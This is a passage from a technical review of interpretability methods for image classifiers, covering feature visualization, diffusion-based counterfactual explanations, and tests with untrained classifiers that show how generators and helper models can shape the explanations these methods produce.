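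Augustin and colleagues also examined a neuron in another network, ResNet-50, which contributes to the class "fiddler crab". Earlier researchers had labelled it spurious, meaning that it responds to something other than the crab. Starting from real test photographs, Augustin and colleagues raised or lowered its activation while penalizing changes to the crab. Raising it added sand and lowering it removed the sand. They then measured the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab", and compared their results with an earlier method that uses no generator:

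| Version of the picture | First photograph: activation (confidence) | Second photograph: activation (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.24 (0.93) | 1.31 (0.86) |
| Raised with DiG-IN, more sand | 5.74 (0.99) | 3.10 (0.95) |
| Lowered with DiG-IN, sand removed | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.17 (0.16) |
| Raised without a generator | 9.76 (0.00) | 10.06 (0.00) |

The fall in confidence is good evidence that the classifier relies on the background, since the crab stayed almost the same. It is weaker evidence that sand in particular is responsible, because Stable Diffusion replaced the sand with something else and may also have changed shadows or edges. The method in the last row, which uses no generator, activated the neuron far more strongly, but it produced artificial patterns that made the classifier's confidence in the class collapse.

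In a separate test, they started from photographs of other classes and strengthened a feature that earlier work had linked to great white sharks. In pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, only the water surface changed noticeably, but the classifier's label changed to "great white shark". When their generated images suggested that a version of CLIP mislabelled waffles as waffle irons, they searched a large photo collection and found real waffles that it mislabelled this way. This is the strongest kind of check because the generator played no part in making the photographs. A similar search for crabs on and off sand would test the fiddler crab result.

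### Do synthetic images help people predict the network?

If real photographs can confirm what a synthetic image suggests, they might also work as the explanation. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared photographs with synthetic images as explanations of GoogLeNet. The synthetic images came from the method in *Feature Visualization*, which has no learned generator. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more.

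Ten participants chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. They also answered faster with photographs. Without any examples, they were close to chance (50 percent). The gap between synthetic images and photographs was larger in another experiment with 23 people (72 versus 91 percent). Experts did no better than laypeople, and using channels known to be easy to interpret made no significant difference.

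One objection is that the new pictures were also photographs, which gives photographs an advantage as examples. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually use such explanations to understand how a network treats natural images. A harder objection is that the participants may have relied on correlations. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a viewer shown photographs of whole dogs can predict that another dog will activate it without knowing that the eyes are the cause. Synthetic images are supposed to avoid this problem.

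Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered one square of each. In one copy, they covered the square that lowered the activation most, and in the other, the square that lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knew that the channel responds to eyes would pick the copy with the eyes visible. The researchers recruited 323 people online and showed each person only one type of example.

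Participants who saw synthetic images were right in 67 percent of trials. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything but the key region blurred scored between 66 and 67 percent. Participants who saw no examples scored 60 percent, and always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored about 63 percent. The task is limited because a square of fixed size may cover the relevant feature badly. Still, Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of the special causal insight that synthetic images were supposed to provide.

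Both experiments tested one method with a fairly weak prior, so they don't establish how useful images from a GAN or diffusion model would be. They do set a demanding standard, because a collection of photographs is in one sense the strictest possible prior, one that limits the search to pictures a camera took.

### A network that shows one thing and does another

Synthetic images may predict so poorly partly because the network handles them differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) first showed that someone could build such a difference into a network on purpose. A classifier altered this way can make visualizations deceptive even without a biased generator.

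Their "fooling circuit" needs six units. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. Add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is an easy distinction, because a search that starts from noise looks unnatural at every step. Then connect three more units, with $k$ a very large number:

$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE) \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E)) \qquad A = B + C$$

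For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the large negative term switches $B$ off and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic image, $E = 0$, so $C$ is off and $A$ equals $D$. The unit $A$ therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. A variation of the circuit made units display the Mona Lisa. Manipulating every output unit of GoogLeNet lowered its accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. The drop occurred because $E$ occasionally had the wrong value for an image.

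Geirhos and colleagues also found a method that doesn't need $E$. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units to a ResNet-50 with a threshold so high that no photograph in the training set activated them. The search for an image that strongly activates a unit crosses this threshold, and the added units then determine what the image shows. All 512 visualizations in one layer became nearly identical, but the network's accuracy didn't change.

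Few networks contain a deliberate trick, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar split in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They visualized its output units, fed the visualizations back into the network, and compared the activations in every layer with those from real photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class usually score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. If the network processes a synthetic cat image like a cat photograph, the score should be well above 0 in most layers.

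The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A score near 0 means the synthetic cat was about as similar to cat photographs as an airplane or a pizza would be. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat can have different textures, but the low scores extended into layers where earlier work had found units for complex shapes and parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. They tested the method from *Feature Visualization*, so it is unclear how images from a generator would score.

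Their third argument is mathematical and applies more widely. If a visualization shows the exact images at which a unit's activation $f$ is highest and lowest, together with both values, then without further information the safest guess for the activation on any other image is halfway between the two values. This guess is wrong by at most $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. They prove that no method of reading the visualization can guarantee a smaller error, even if one knows that $f$ is a neural network. For every unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes that behaves very differently elsewhere. This worst-case result doesn't show that typical visualizations mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, such as real examples.

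### Too weak or too strong

With a weak prior, the search finds images that activate the unit strongly but that the network processes differently from photographs. A stronger prior keeps the images natural but also adds content, and a viewer can't tell how much of the image came from the prior.

Zhou and colleagues treat the balance as something to adjust. They use a diffusion model that has learned a distribution of natural images $p(x)$, and aim to draw samples from

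$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

When $\beta = 0$, the samples come from the diffusion model alone. As $\beta$ grows, the unit has more influence, so a high $\beta$ means low prior strength. Drawing samples also avoids a problem with searching for a single best image. For example, if every pixel varies independently around grey, the most probable image is plain grey, although almost no sample looks like that.

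Zhou and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, using a helper model to break its activity into separate features. One feature seemed to concern tennis. At lower activations, the pictures mostly showed green surfaces and court markings, often without a ball. At higher activations, they consistently showed a ball, and the surroundings varied more. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the feature covers both the court and the ball, but a diffusion model that has learned to draw tennis scenes might also have added some of the court itself. Someone who used only one activation level would have described the feature differently.

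In another experiment, they kept a feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while increasingly rewarding the picture for matching a description of a great white shark. The subject of the picture changed dramatically. Very different pictures can therefore produce similarly high activations, and a preference from outside the network under study can entirely determine which one appears.

Common quality scores may not reveal this. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, one image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and another barely moved, from 6.78 to 6.74. Both were still higher than MACO's scores of 0.42 and 4.49, even though a face generator is an odd choice for visualizing a hundred randomly chosen features. Four human raters also judged the ImageNet model's pictures clearer than MACO's, but clarity is a form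 of plausibility. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that the classifier uses but that doesn't look natural.

Restricting the search to text makes the prior stronger still. *DEXTER* (2025) leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged and searches only for a written prompt whose picture activates the chosen neurons. This suits features that have a name. But for a wing-like feature in DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues reached an activation of only 1.4 with DEXTER, compared with about 15 for other methods. The user can at least tell from a low activation that the picture doesn't show what the feature responds to.

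VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, uses real photographs instead of a generator. It feeds these reference photographs through the network being explained and records how strongly each channel responds across the picture. It then adjusts a new image until the network's responses to it have a similar distribution. This discourages images that repeat one feature many times, such as a dog's eye, because real photographs rarely do. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images were easier to match to the right class or to describe than those from earlier methods.

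The reference photographs are still a prior, though, with their own correlations. If most photographs of a bird's beak also contain grass, matching the network's responses to them will tend to produce grass. VITAL reduces this by giving more weight to responses that contribute to the chosen unit. It identifies them with a separate method that traces a network's output back through its layers, so the result depends on how well that method works. VITAL's images also look more like paintings than photographs. Görgün and colleagues think diffusion models are a promising way to make them realistic, if researchers can first prevent those models from adding their own artifacts.

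*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies the special case where the network being explained is itself a diffusion model. The search starts from a picture that the model generates with the chosen feature strengthened, then adjusts the picture to raise the feature's activation further. Because the starting picture comes from the model being explained, it doesn't carry the biases of an unrelated generator. But it already contains whatever else the model tends to draw alongside the feature, so the problem of entanglement returns.

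## How do counterfactual methods mix the classifier's signal with the generator's?

In a counterfactual method, the classifier under study supplies the direction of the change, usually through its gradient, and the generator produces the changed image. Most methods also use helper models, masks or penalties that can affect the image. The main designs differ in how much of the change is determined by something other than the classifier.

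### Classifier guidance

Most diffusion-based methods build on *classifier guidance*, which steers a diffusion model's denoising steps with the gradient of a classifier. At each step, the diffusion model receives a noisy picture $x_t$ and outputs a mean $\mu(x_t)$ and a variance $\Sigma(x_t)$ for the slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$. Without guidance, the next picture is a random draw around that mean. Guidance shifts the mean first:

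$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x_t) + s\,\Sigma(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t),\; \Sigma(x_t)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the target class, $p(y \mid x_t)$ is the classifier's probability for it, and $s$ is a scale factor. The classifier affects only the shift, while the generator supplies the mean at every step and also influences the shift through $\Sigma$, which determines how far each pixel moves.

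The earlier portrait example shows how this can add a beard. The classifier uses only the darkness of the hair $x_1$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the fullness of the beard $x_2$ in the generator's training data. Suppose guidance pushes with a strength of 2 along $x_1$ and 0 along $x_2$. If the sampling is exact and the features follow a normal distribution, the average portrait moves by the covariance matrix times this push:

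$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier's guidance never directly changes the beard, but the beard still changes by 1.6. Guidance darkens the hair, and the next denoising steps make the beard fuller because dark hair and full beards were correlated in the generator's training data.

Raising $s$ enlarges both changes in the same proportion, so it doesn't help. A penalty on distance from the original shrinks the beard change relative to the hair change, as in the earlier calculation.

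### Showing the classifier a clean picture

Guidance originally used a classifier trained on noisy pictures. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie point out that this seriously limits its use for explanations, because the classifier being explained is usually trained only on clean photographs. When they took that classifier's gradient directly at the noisy picture, only 19.7 percent of the edits changed its prediction.

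DiME, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, therefore produces a clean picture before computing the gradient. It adds noise to the photograph up to step 60 of 200. At each denoising step, it runs the diffusion model without guidance until the picture is clean, runs the classifier on the result, and uses the gradient to guide a single step from the noisy picture. This takes about $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ runs of the diffusion model, close to the 1,800 they report.

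DVCE, the method that Augustin and colleagues present in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, estimates the clean picture in one step instead. It subtracts the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ that the diffusion model estimates and rescales the result:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Both methods give the classifier the kind of input it learned from, but the generator fills in whatever the noise hid. If it fills in a beard, the gradient shows how to change a bearded portrait, even if the person in the photograph has no beard.

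Neither method adds the full amount of noise. Noise hides fine detail before it hides the overall layout, so a partly noised photograph still determines the rough layout of the edited image. DVCE starts from step 100 of 200. In trials, Augustin and colleagues found that this starting point, together with a penalty on changed pixels, gave meaningful edits that stayed close to the original. More noise would let the generator determine more of the picture, while little could change with less.

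Even DiME's smaller amount of noise erases details that the generator then has to redraw. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed slight changes in pendants and hands, whose exact shapes DiME failed to reproduce. DiME limits such changes partly with a perceptual loss, which compares two pictures by the activations they cause in another trained network. This network is another helper model that can shape the explanation, because the loss only slightly penalizes changes that barely affect the network's activations.

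Jeanneret and colleagues tested the generator's own effect by running the same process without any guidance on a small random set of portraits. The classifier's answer changed for 8.6 percent of them, compared with 97.9 percent for DiME, so guidance is responsible for most of the flips. The 8.6 percent doesn't measure how much of the visible change comes from the generator, because the generator may redraw a pendant, for example, without changing the classifier's answer.

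### A second classifier in the loop

Although DVCE shows the classifier a clean picture, its edits resembled adversarial examples when Augustin and colleagues guided the diffusion model with an ordinary classifier. In one case, the classifier labelled a picture of a ladybug "weevil" with 99 percent confidence, although the picture had hardly changed.

Their solution, *cone projection*, brings in a robust classifier. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under study and $w$ the gradient of the robust classifier. All directions within 30 degrees of $v$ form a cone. If $w$ lies inside the cone, DVCE simply follows $w$. Otherwise, it follows the direction in the cone that is closest to $w$:

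$$u = \cos 30^\circ \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} + \sin 30^\circ \, \frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp \rVert} \approx 0.87 \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} + 0.5 \, \frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp \rVert}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. Small steps in any direction inside the cone raise the target score of the classifier under study, so the edit can still change its prediction.

For the same reason, we can't tell from a flip how much the robust classifier contributed. Suppose the classifier under study uses only hair and the robust classifier uses only beards, so $v = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$. DVCE then moves along $(0.87, 0.5)$. By the time the hair has changed by 2, the beard has changed by 1.15, before the diffusion model adds anything.

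The robust classifier may shape the visible result even more than these proportions suggest. The gradient $v$ produced almost no visible change when DVCE used it alone, so much of the visible change could come from $w_\perp$. After examining this contribution, Farid and colleagues concluded that the changes can't be attributed solely to the classifier under study.

Augustin and colleagues criticize an earlier method for using a class-conditional GAN, which takes the target class as an input, because it "might introduce a bias". Their own diffusion model doesn't use class labels, but their robust classifier learned the ImageNet classes from labelled photographs, so it brings in outside information about the target class in much the same way. They acknowledge that relying on a robust model is a limitation and suggest replacing that model with another way to clean up the gradient.

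DVCE also rescales the gradient to a fixed length relative to the diffusion model's mean. This lets the same settings work for many pictures and classifiers, but it discards information about how strongly the classifier responds. Even when no possible change would affect the classifier's output much, the rescaled gradient is as large as it would be for a classifier that responds strongly.

These shared components make it harder to compare classifiers. For each of three classifiers, Augustin and colleagues edited a picture of a mosque into a stupa and into a church. The edits mostly changed roofs and towers, so the researchers took these to be the most prominent features for all three classifiers. However, all three sets of edits used the same diffusion model and the same robust classifier, which could explain part of the agreement.

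The DVCE user study doesn't resolve this. Twenty people judged the changes meaningful in 62 percent of DVCE's pictures, a higher share than for two other methods. But the classifier in that study was itself robust, so DVCE didn't need cone projection.

### Filtering the classifier's signal

ACE, which Jeanneret and colleagues developed after DiME, uses the diffusion model as a filter. It adds some noise to the photograph, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and runs the classifier on the result. It then passes the gradient back through the denoising steps to the photograph, changes the photograph slightly, and repeats the process. Denoising tends to remove speckle, so the search has to find changes that remain afterward. If the classifier relies on a fine grain that the diffusion model treats as noise, the explanation will probably not show it.

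ACE then identifies the regions that changed most, restores the original pixels everywhere else, and has the diffusion model redraw the changed regions to blend them in. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie compared smile edits with and without this last stage in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. They used FID, which measures how far a set of pictures is from a set of real ones; lower is better. In one version of ACE, the last stage improved FID from 26.1 to 3.2, while the share of edits that flipped the classifier's answer stayed at about 95 percent. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the low score to the original pixels that ACE keeps. A good FID can therefore mean that most of the picture is still the original photograph, and it indicates little about the regions that changed.

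LDCE, the method of Farid and colleagues, uses the diffusion model's implicit classifier to filter the classifier's gradient instead of the picture. At each position in the compressed picture, LDCE measures the angle between the classifier's gradient and the direction given by the implicit classifier. If the angle exceeds a threshold of 45 to 55 degrees, depending on the dataset, LDCE sets the classifier's gradient at that position to zero. The implicit classifier therefore determines which parts of the gradient remain, but adds nothing to them.

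On ImageNet, the filter improved FID from 21.7 to 14.0, but the share of edits that flipped the classifier's answer fell from 98.4 to 83.1 percent. Some of the lost flips were presumably adversarial, which the filter is meant to remove. Others may have depended on features that the classifier uses but the filter discards, like the watermark in the earlier horse example. FID and the flip rate can't show how many of the lost flips were of each kind.

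Farid and colleagues also checked some of their explanations against real photographs. When they edited a misclassified picture of a young bald eagle until the classifier recognized it, the bird gained a white head, which young bald eagles don't have. They then found 50 photographs of young bald eagles on the internet, and the classifier got 88 percent of them wrong. This is good evidence that the classifier has trouble with young eagles, but weaker evidence that the missing white head is the reason. Young eagles also have darker beaks, and a diffusion model is likely to draw a bald eagle with a white head anyway.

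### Fitting the generator to one classifier

*Explaining in Style* gives a formula for the training penalty that ties StylEx's GAN to the classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\big[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big]$$

$C(x)$ is the classifier's output for the original picture, $C(x')$ is its output for the GAN's reconstruction, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty is zero whenever the outputs match, even if different features of the two pictures produce them. A GAN that couldn't draw one sign of a disease could in principle avoid the penalty by exaggerating another.

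In StylEx, the classifier's responses determine which latent coordinates to change, but the GAN determines how each coordinate affects the image. Augustin and colleagues point out that every new classifier requires a new GAN, which makes the method hard to use widely.

TIME, the method in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, avoids this drawback by leaving Stable Diffusion unchanged and learning new "words" for it. Each word is a text embedding, a list of numbers that the model processes like part of a written prompt. TIME first learns a context word for the general look of all the training photographs. It then learns a word for each class from the photographs that the classifier assigns to that class. To edit a photograph, TIME works backwards to a noisy version using the source class's word, then removes the noise using the target class's word.

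At each denoising step, TIME combines two noise estimates:

$$\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, C_{\text{target}}) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, C_{\text{source}})$$

$C_{\text{target}}$ and $C_{\text{source}}$ are the two prompts, and $w$ sets how strongly the edit moves towards the target and away from the source. The method never uses the classifier's gradient, so it avoids adversarial gradients and is useful when someone can see a classifier's outputs but not its weights.

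It also means that TIME learns about the classifier mainly from how it sorts photographs. Suppose one classifier recognizes zebras by their stripes and another recognizes them by the grass behind them. If both sort the training photographs the same way, TIME will learn the same words for both. The explanations for the two classifiers can then differ only by chance or because TIME changes its settings and retries when an edit fails to flip the classifier's answer.

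A counterfactual method can flip a classifier's decision more often without using more information about the classifier. In one experiment, 73.9 percent of TIME's smile edits flipped the decision with a generic description, and 92.9 percent did with a learned context word in its place. TIME learns that word without using the classifier, so the improvement came from a better description of the photographs.

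TIME works less well when a decision depends on a complex scene. For a classifier that decides whether a car should stop or move forward, 81.8 percent of the edits flipped the answer, but the edits changed most of the picture. Jeanneret and colleagues still found some of them informative. In one example, the edit removed red lights and added motion blur when the answer changed from "stop" to "move". The edit doesn't rule out that the blur affected the answer, though a viewer might reasonably guess that the lights mattered.

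### Limiting where the picture can change

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, consider this a basic flaw of methods that can edit the whole picture. In their example, an earlier method edits a photograph of a jay until the classifier labels it a bulbul, another kind of bird. The edit changes the bird's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Sobieski and colleagues argue that such explanations invite confirmation bias. For example, a viewer who expects the classifier to use feathers can point to the changed feathers and ignore the caption.

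The method RCSB allows changes only inside a region chosen in advance. Its generator, which is related to diffusion models, was trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, and the classifier's gradient guides the filling. The user can draw the region by hand, for instance around a bird's head, or RCSB can choose it with Integrated Gradients, which scores how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's output. RCSB then adds up the scores within small squares and selects the squares with the highest totals.

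If only the head changes and the classifier's answer flips, something about the new head caused the flip. This is an advantage over an edit that also changes the branch and the caption. But the generator still draws the new head, and it may change the beak, eye and colour together even if only one of them matters. The selected region can also exclude the most important feature. For example, if the classifier relies mainly on the caption and the user selects the head, the explanation will show only how changing the head affects the answer.

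Flips can also be common when edits are restricted to a region. RCSB's edits between zebras and sorrel horses changed only a tenth of each picture, yet 94.7 percent of them flipped the classifier's answer. A flip after a change to the head therefore doesn't show that the classifier normally relies on the head more than on other parts.

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) also use a separate explanation method to select the region to change. They then discard parts of the adversarial gradient and use a latent diffusion model to draw the change, so they don't need a robust classifier.

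*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lets the editable region change during denoising. At each step, the method finds the pixels where the classifier's gradient is strongest, usually the top 10 percent, or the top 5 percent for smiles. The diffusion model can change only those pixels and a narrow border around them. Everywhere else, the method puts back the original photograph with the amount of noise appropriate to that step. MaskDiME reuses existing diffusion models and replaces DiME's repeated denoising with a one-step estimate, which makes it more than 30 times faster than DiME.

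A comparison by Guo and colleagues gives some idea of how much unnecessary change a mask can prevent. They strengthened the guidance until every smile edit flipped the classifier's answer, with or without a mask, and used a separate network to count how many facial attributes changed. The average was 5.7 without a mask and 2.7 with one, so more than half of the changes in the unmasked edits were unnecessary for the flip. These extra changes didn't all come from the generator's tendencies, however, since Guo and colleagues attribute the poor quality of the unmasked pictures to strong, unconstrained gradients.

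They also measured how much the edits varied when only the random noise changed, and DiME scored 0.21 to MaskDiME's 0.04. Jeanneret and colleagues count DiME's variety as an advantage, because there can be several valid ways to change one decision. But the photograph and the classifier were the same in every run, so the differences come from the noise and how the generator processed it. Guo and colleagues think DiME's score is inflated because DiME often alters irrelevant parts of the background.

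MaskDiME gives the classifier more control over where the picture changes, but the generator still draws what appears there. The quality of the mask also depends on the quality of the gradient. Guo and colleagues note that gradients can be noisy for classifiers with many classes, such as those trained on ImageNet, and that there are no known correct explanations to compare the results with.

### Using a general-purpose generator

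Many earlier methods use a generator trained on the same kind of pictures as the classifier, and sometimes on the same dataset. This can make it especially hard to tell the two models' contributions apart. If blond hair and makeup often appear together in that dataset, both models may learn the connection, and makeup in an edited portrait could come from either model.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) uses large pretrained generators without further training. It uses Stable Diffusion 3 for ordinary photographs and PathLDM, a diffusion model for microscope images of tissue, for those images. Zeid and Bender argue that models trained on diverse data have an advantage over "potentially biased task-specific generators". A general-purpose generator is less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one small dataset, and using one avoids having to train a new generator. SCE-LITE-HQ takes 0.66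 seconds per picture, compared with 27 seconds for DiME.

But a general-purpose generator has its own biases. Farid and colleagues, whose method can also use Stable Diffusion, warn that social biases in such models may lead to misleading explanations, and that the models may perform poorly in specialized fields such as medicine.

It can be hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier or the generator. When Zeid and Bender's method edited high-resolution portraits for a blond-hair classifier, it changed the colour of the eyes as well as the hair. They conclude that it discovered a *confounder*, a feature that the classifier may use because it often accompanies blond hair. An older method had missed the eyes, which they attribute to its lower resolution. But blond hair and blue eyes also go together in many photographs outside this dataset, so the generator, Stable Diffusion, could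 have changed the eyes because of an association it learned in its own training. Changing only the eyes and checking the classifier's response would help distinguish the two explanations.

SCE-LITE-HQ also guides its edits with the gradient of a *surrogate* instead of the classifier under study. Zeid and Bender train this second network to imitate the classifier's outputs but have smoother gradients. Its training includes blends of different pictures, less extreme labels and adversarial examples. If the surrogate relies on broader shapes than the original classifier does, the explanation may show those shapes.

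The evaluation also depends on a surrogate. Zeid and Bender count a flip as non-adversarial if the edit also changes a smoothed classifier's prediction. On the blond-hair task, 44.4 percent of flips met this test with the original classifier's gradient and 86.7 percent with the surrogate's. Some of the improvement probably comes from less noise in the edits, but a method that follows a smoothed classifier's gradient also has an advantage when a similar classifier is used to evaluate the result.

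Zeid and Bender also report that retraining with SCE-LITE-HQ's counterfactuals removed 47.9 percent of a tissue classifier's errors, about twice as much as the next best method. They see this as a benefit of generators trained on diverse data. But PathLDM, the generator used for tissue, specializes in such images, and SCE-LITE-HQ differs from the other methods in more than its generator. On portraits, where SCE-LITE-HQ used Stable Diffusion 3, retraining removed 21.6 percent of the errors, almost the same as with DiME and a dataset-specific generator (21.7 percent).

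The table below lists each method's components and the main steps where something other than the classifier under study can affect the picture.

| Method | Generator | Other helpers | Where content can come from outside the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Diffusion model without class labels | Network that compares pictures (perceptual loss) | The generator completes the picture before the classifier sees it and redraws details lost to noise |
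| DVCE | Diffusion model without class labels | Robust classifier | Cone projection adds the robust classifier's direction, and denoising redraws lost details |
| ACE | Diffusion model without class labels | None | Denoising limits which changes survive, and the last stage redraws the changed regions |
| LDCE | Latent diffusion model with class or text input | The generator's implicit classifier | The filter removes parts of the gradient, and the decoder fills in fine detail |
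| TIME | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Learned text embeddings | The word for a class can absorb anything its photographs have in common |
| StylEx | StyleGAN trained for one classifier | Encoder that reconstructs the photograph | One latent coordinate can change several attributes together |
| RCSB | Model that fills in missing regions | Integrated Gradients, or a user who selects the region | The choice of region excludes other features, and the generator fills the region |
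| MaskDiME | Existing diffusion model without class labels | Network that compares pictures (perceptual loss) | The generator draws everything inside the mask |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | Stable Diffusion 3 or PathLDM | Smoothed surrogate of the classifier | The surrogate sets the direction, and the pretrained generator draws the change |

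## What do tests with random classifiers and planted flaws show?

Checking whether an explanation of a classifier is right requires knowing which features the classifier uses. One solution is to run the explanation procedure on a *null classifier*, which is known not to use the feature in question. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing about leopards, so if its explanations look like leopards, the resemblance must come from another part of the procedure. Another solution is to deliberately make a classifier depend on a particular feature (a *planted flaw*) and see whether the explanations reveal it.

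### Explaining an untrained network

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, made counterfactuals for six networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and for an AlexNet with random weights. They edited 300 photographs, 50 from each of six classes, towards 11 target classes each. Across the seven networks and four versions of the method, this produced 92,400 edited pictures. Their main results use only the most closely related target for each class, such as leopard for cheetah and carbonara for mashed potato, which leaves 300 edits per network and version.

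The basic version follows DVCE in using a diffusion model trained without class labels and a robust classifier that contributes through cone projection. Väth and colleagues checked whether the network under study classified each edited picture as the target class, and whether several other trained networks did too. If the other networks also assign the target class, such as leopard, the picture is probably more than an adversarial example.

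The untrained network put none of its 300 edited pictures in the target class, but the judges put 14 to 23 percent of them there. One of the five judges was the robust classifier that had helped make the pictures, but leaving it out doesn't change this range.

Väth and colleagues attribute the result to the robust classifier, and the formula for cone projection suggests how it happens. In a picture with 150,528 numbers, two unrelated directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so DVCE combines 0.87 parts of the untrained network's meaningless gradient with 0.5 parts of the robust classifier's gradient. The diffusion model probably removes much of the untrained network's gradient because it resembles noise, which leaves mostly a push towards the robust classifier's version of a leopard. When the robust classifier was itself the network under study, and so supplied the only classifier gradient,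 the judges put 66 to 76 percent of the pictures in the target class.

Without cone projection, the judges put only 0 to 4 percent of the untrained network's pictures in the target class. The diffusion model was still in use, so the leopards that appeared with cone projection came mainly from the helper model. The low percentage also shows that the judges don't mistake many ordinary cheetahs for leopards.

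The diffusion model may still have added something. The pictures changed even without cone projection, as their perceptual distance from the original photographs fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The judges detect a change only if it affects which ImageNet class they choose. A diffusion model trained without labels isn't particularly likely to turn cheetahs into leopards, but it could redraw the grass or the animal's face without affecting the judges' answers.

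The helper's influence also varied with the classes. Across the six main pairs, the standard deviation of the judges' figures was 11 to 16 percentage points. When the target was less closely related to the original class, as in turning a cheetah into a pizza, the judges put only 5 to 8 percent of the untrained network's pictures in the target class.

Measuring realism wouldn't have revealed the problem. FID, a realism score for which lower is better, was 1.18 for the untrained network's pictures and 1.16 for a trained AlexNet's. The robust classifier's pictures scored worse than both, at 1.87.

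Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any edit that the classifier under study doesn't put in the target class. This would remove all the untrained network's pictures, but not the helper's contribution to explanations of a trained classifier. An edit still passes the check if faint noise flips the trained classifier's answer while the robust classifier adds spots.

### The same comparison for trained networks

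The table shows the percentage of edited pictures that each network, and the range of judges, put in the target class.

| Network under study | Its own answer, with cone projection | Its own answer, without | Judges, with cone projection | Judges, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 84 | 84 | 66–76 | 65–76 |
| U-Net trained on noisy pictures | 99 | 95 | 36–57 | 5–30 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 83 | 28–54 | 1–20 |
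| Swin | 90 | 71 | 30–64 | 1–28 |
| AlexNet | 99 | 98 | 32–43 | 3–10 |
| SimCLR | 45 | 57 | 7–20 | 1–3 |
| Untrained AlexNet | 0 | 0 | 14–23 | 0–4 |

Cone projection makes no difference to the robust classifier, because it only combines that classifier's gradient with itself. For the other trained networks, the judges' agreement fell sharply without cone projection. Väth and colleagues conclude that it is critical for producing real counterfactuals instead of adversarial examples.

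These falls are harder to interpret than the one for the untrained network. The robust classifier may have produced the leopard features itself, as it did for the untrained network. Or a trained network may have learned real leopard features, and the robust classifier may only have helped to separate them from the noise in that network's gradient. Both explanations fit the same figures. Subtracting the untrained network's 14 to 23 percent wouldn't separate them, because the robust classifier's contribution depends on how closely its gradient agrees with that of the network under study.

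In some comparisons, training made little difference. The robust classifier assigned 21 percent of the untrained network's pictures to the target class, compared with 28 percent of ConvNeXt's, although ConvNeXt labels 87.8 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. SimCLR, which learned its features without class labels and reaches 74.2 percent accuracy, did worse than the untrained network with every judge. Väth and colleagues suspect that its gradient often conflicts with the robust classifier's, so combining the two produces no useful change.

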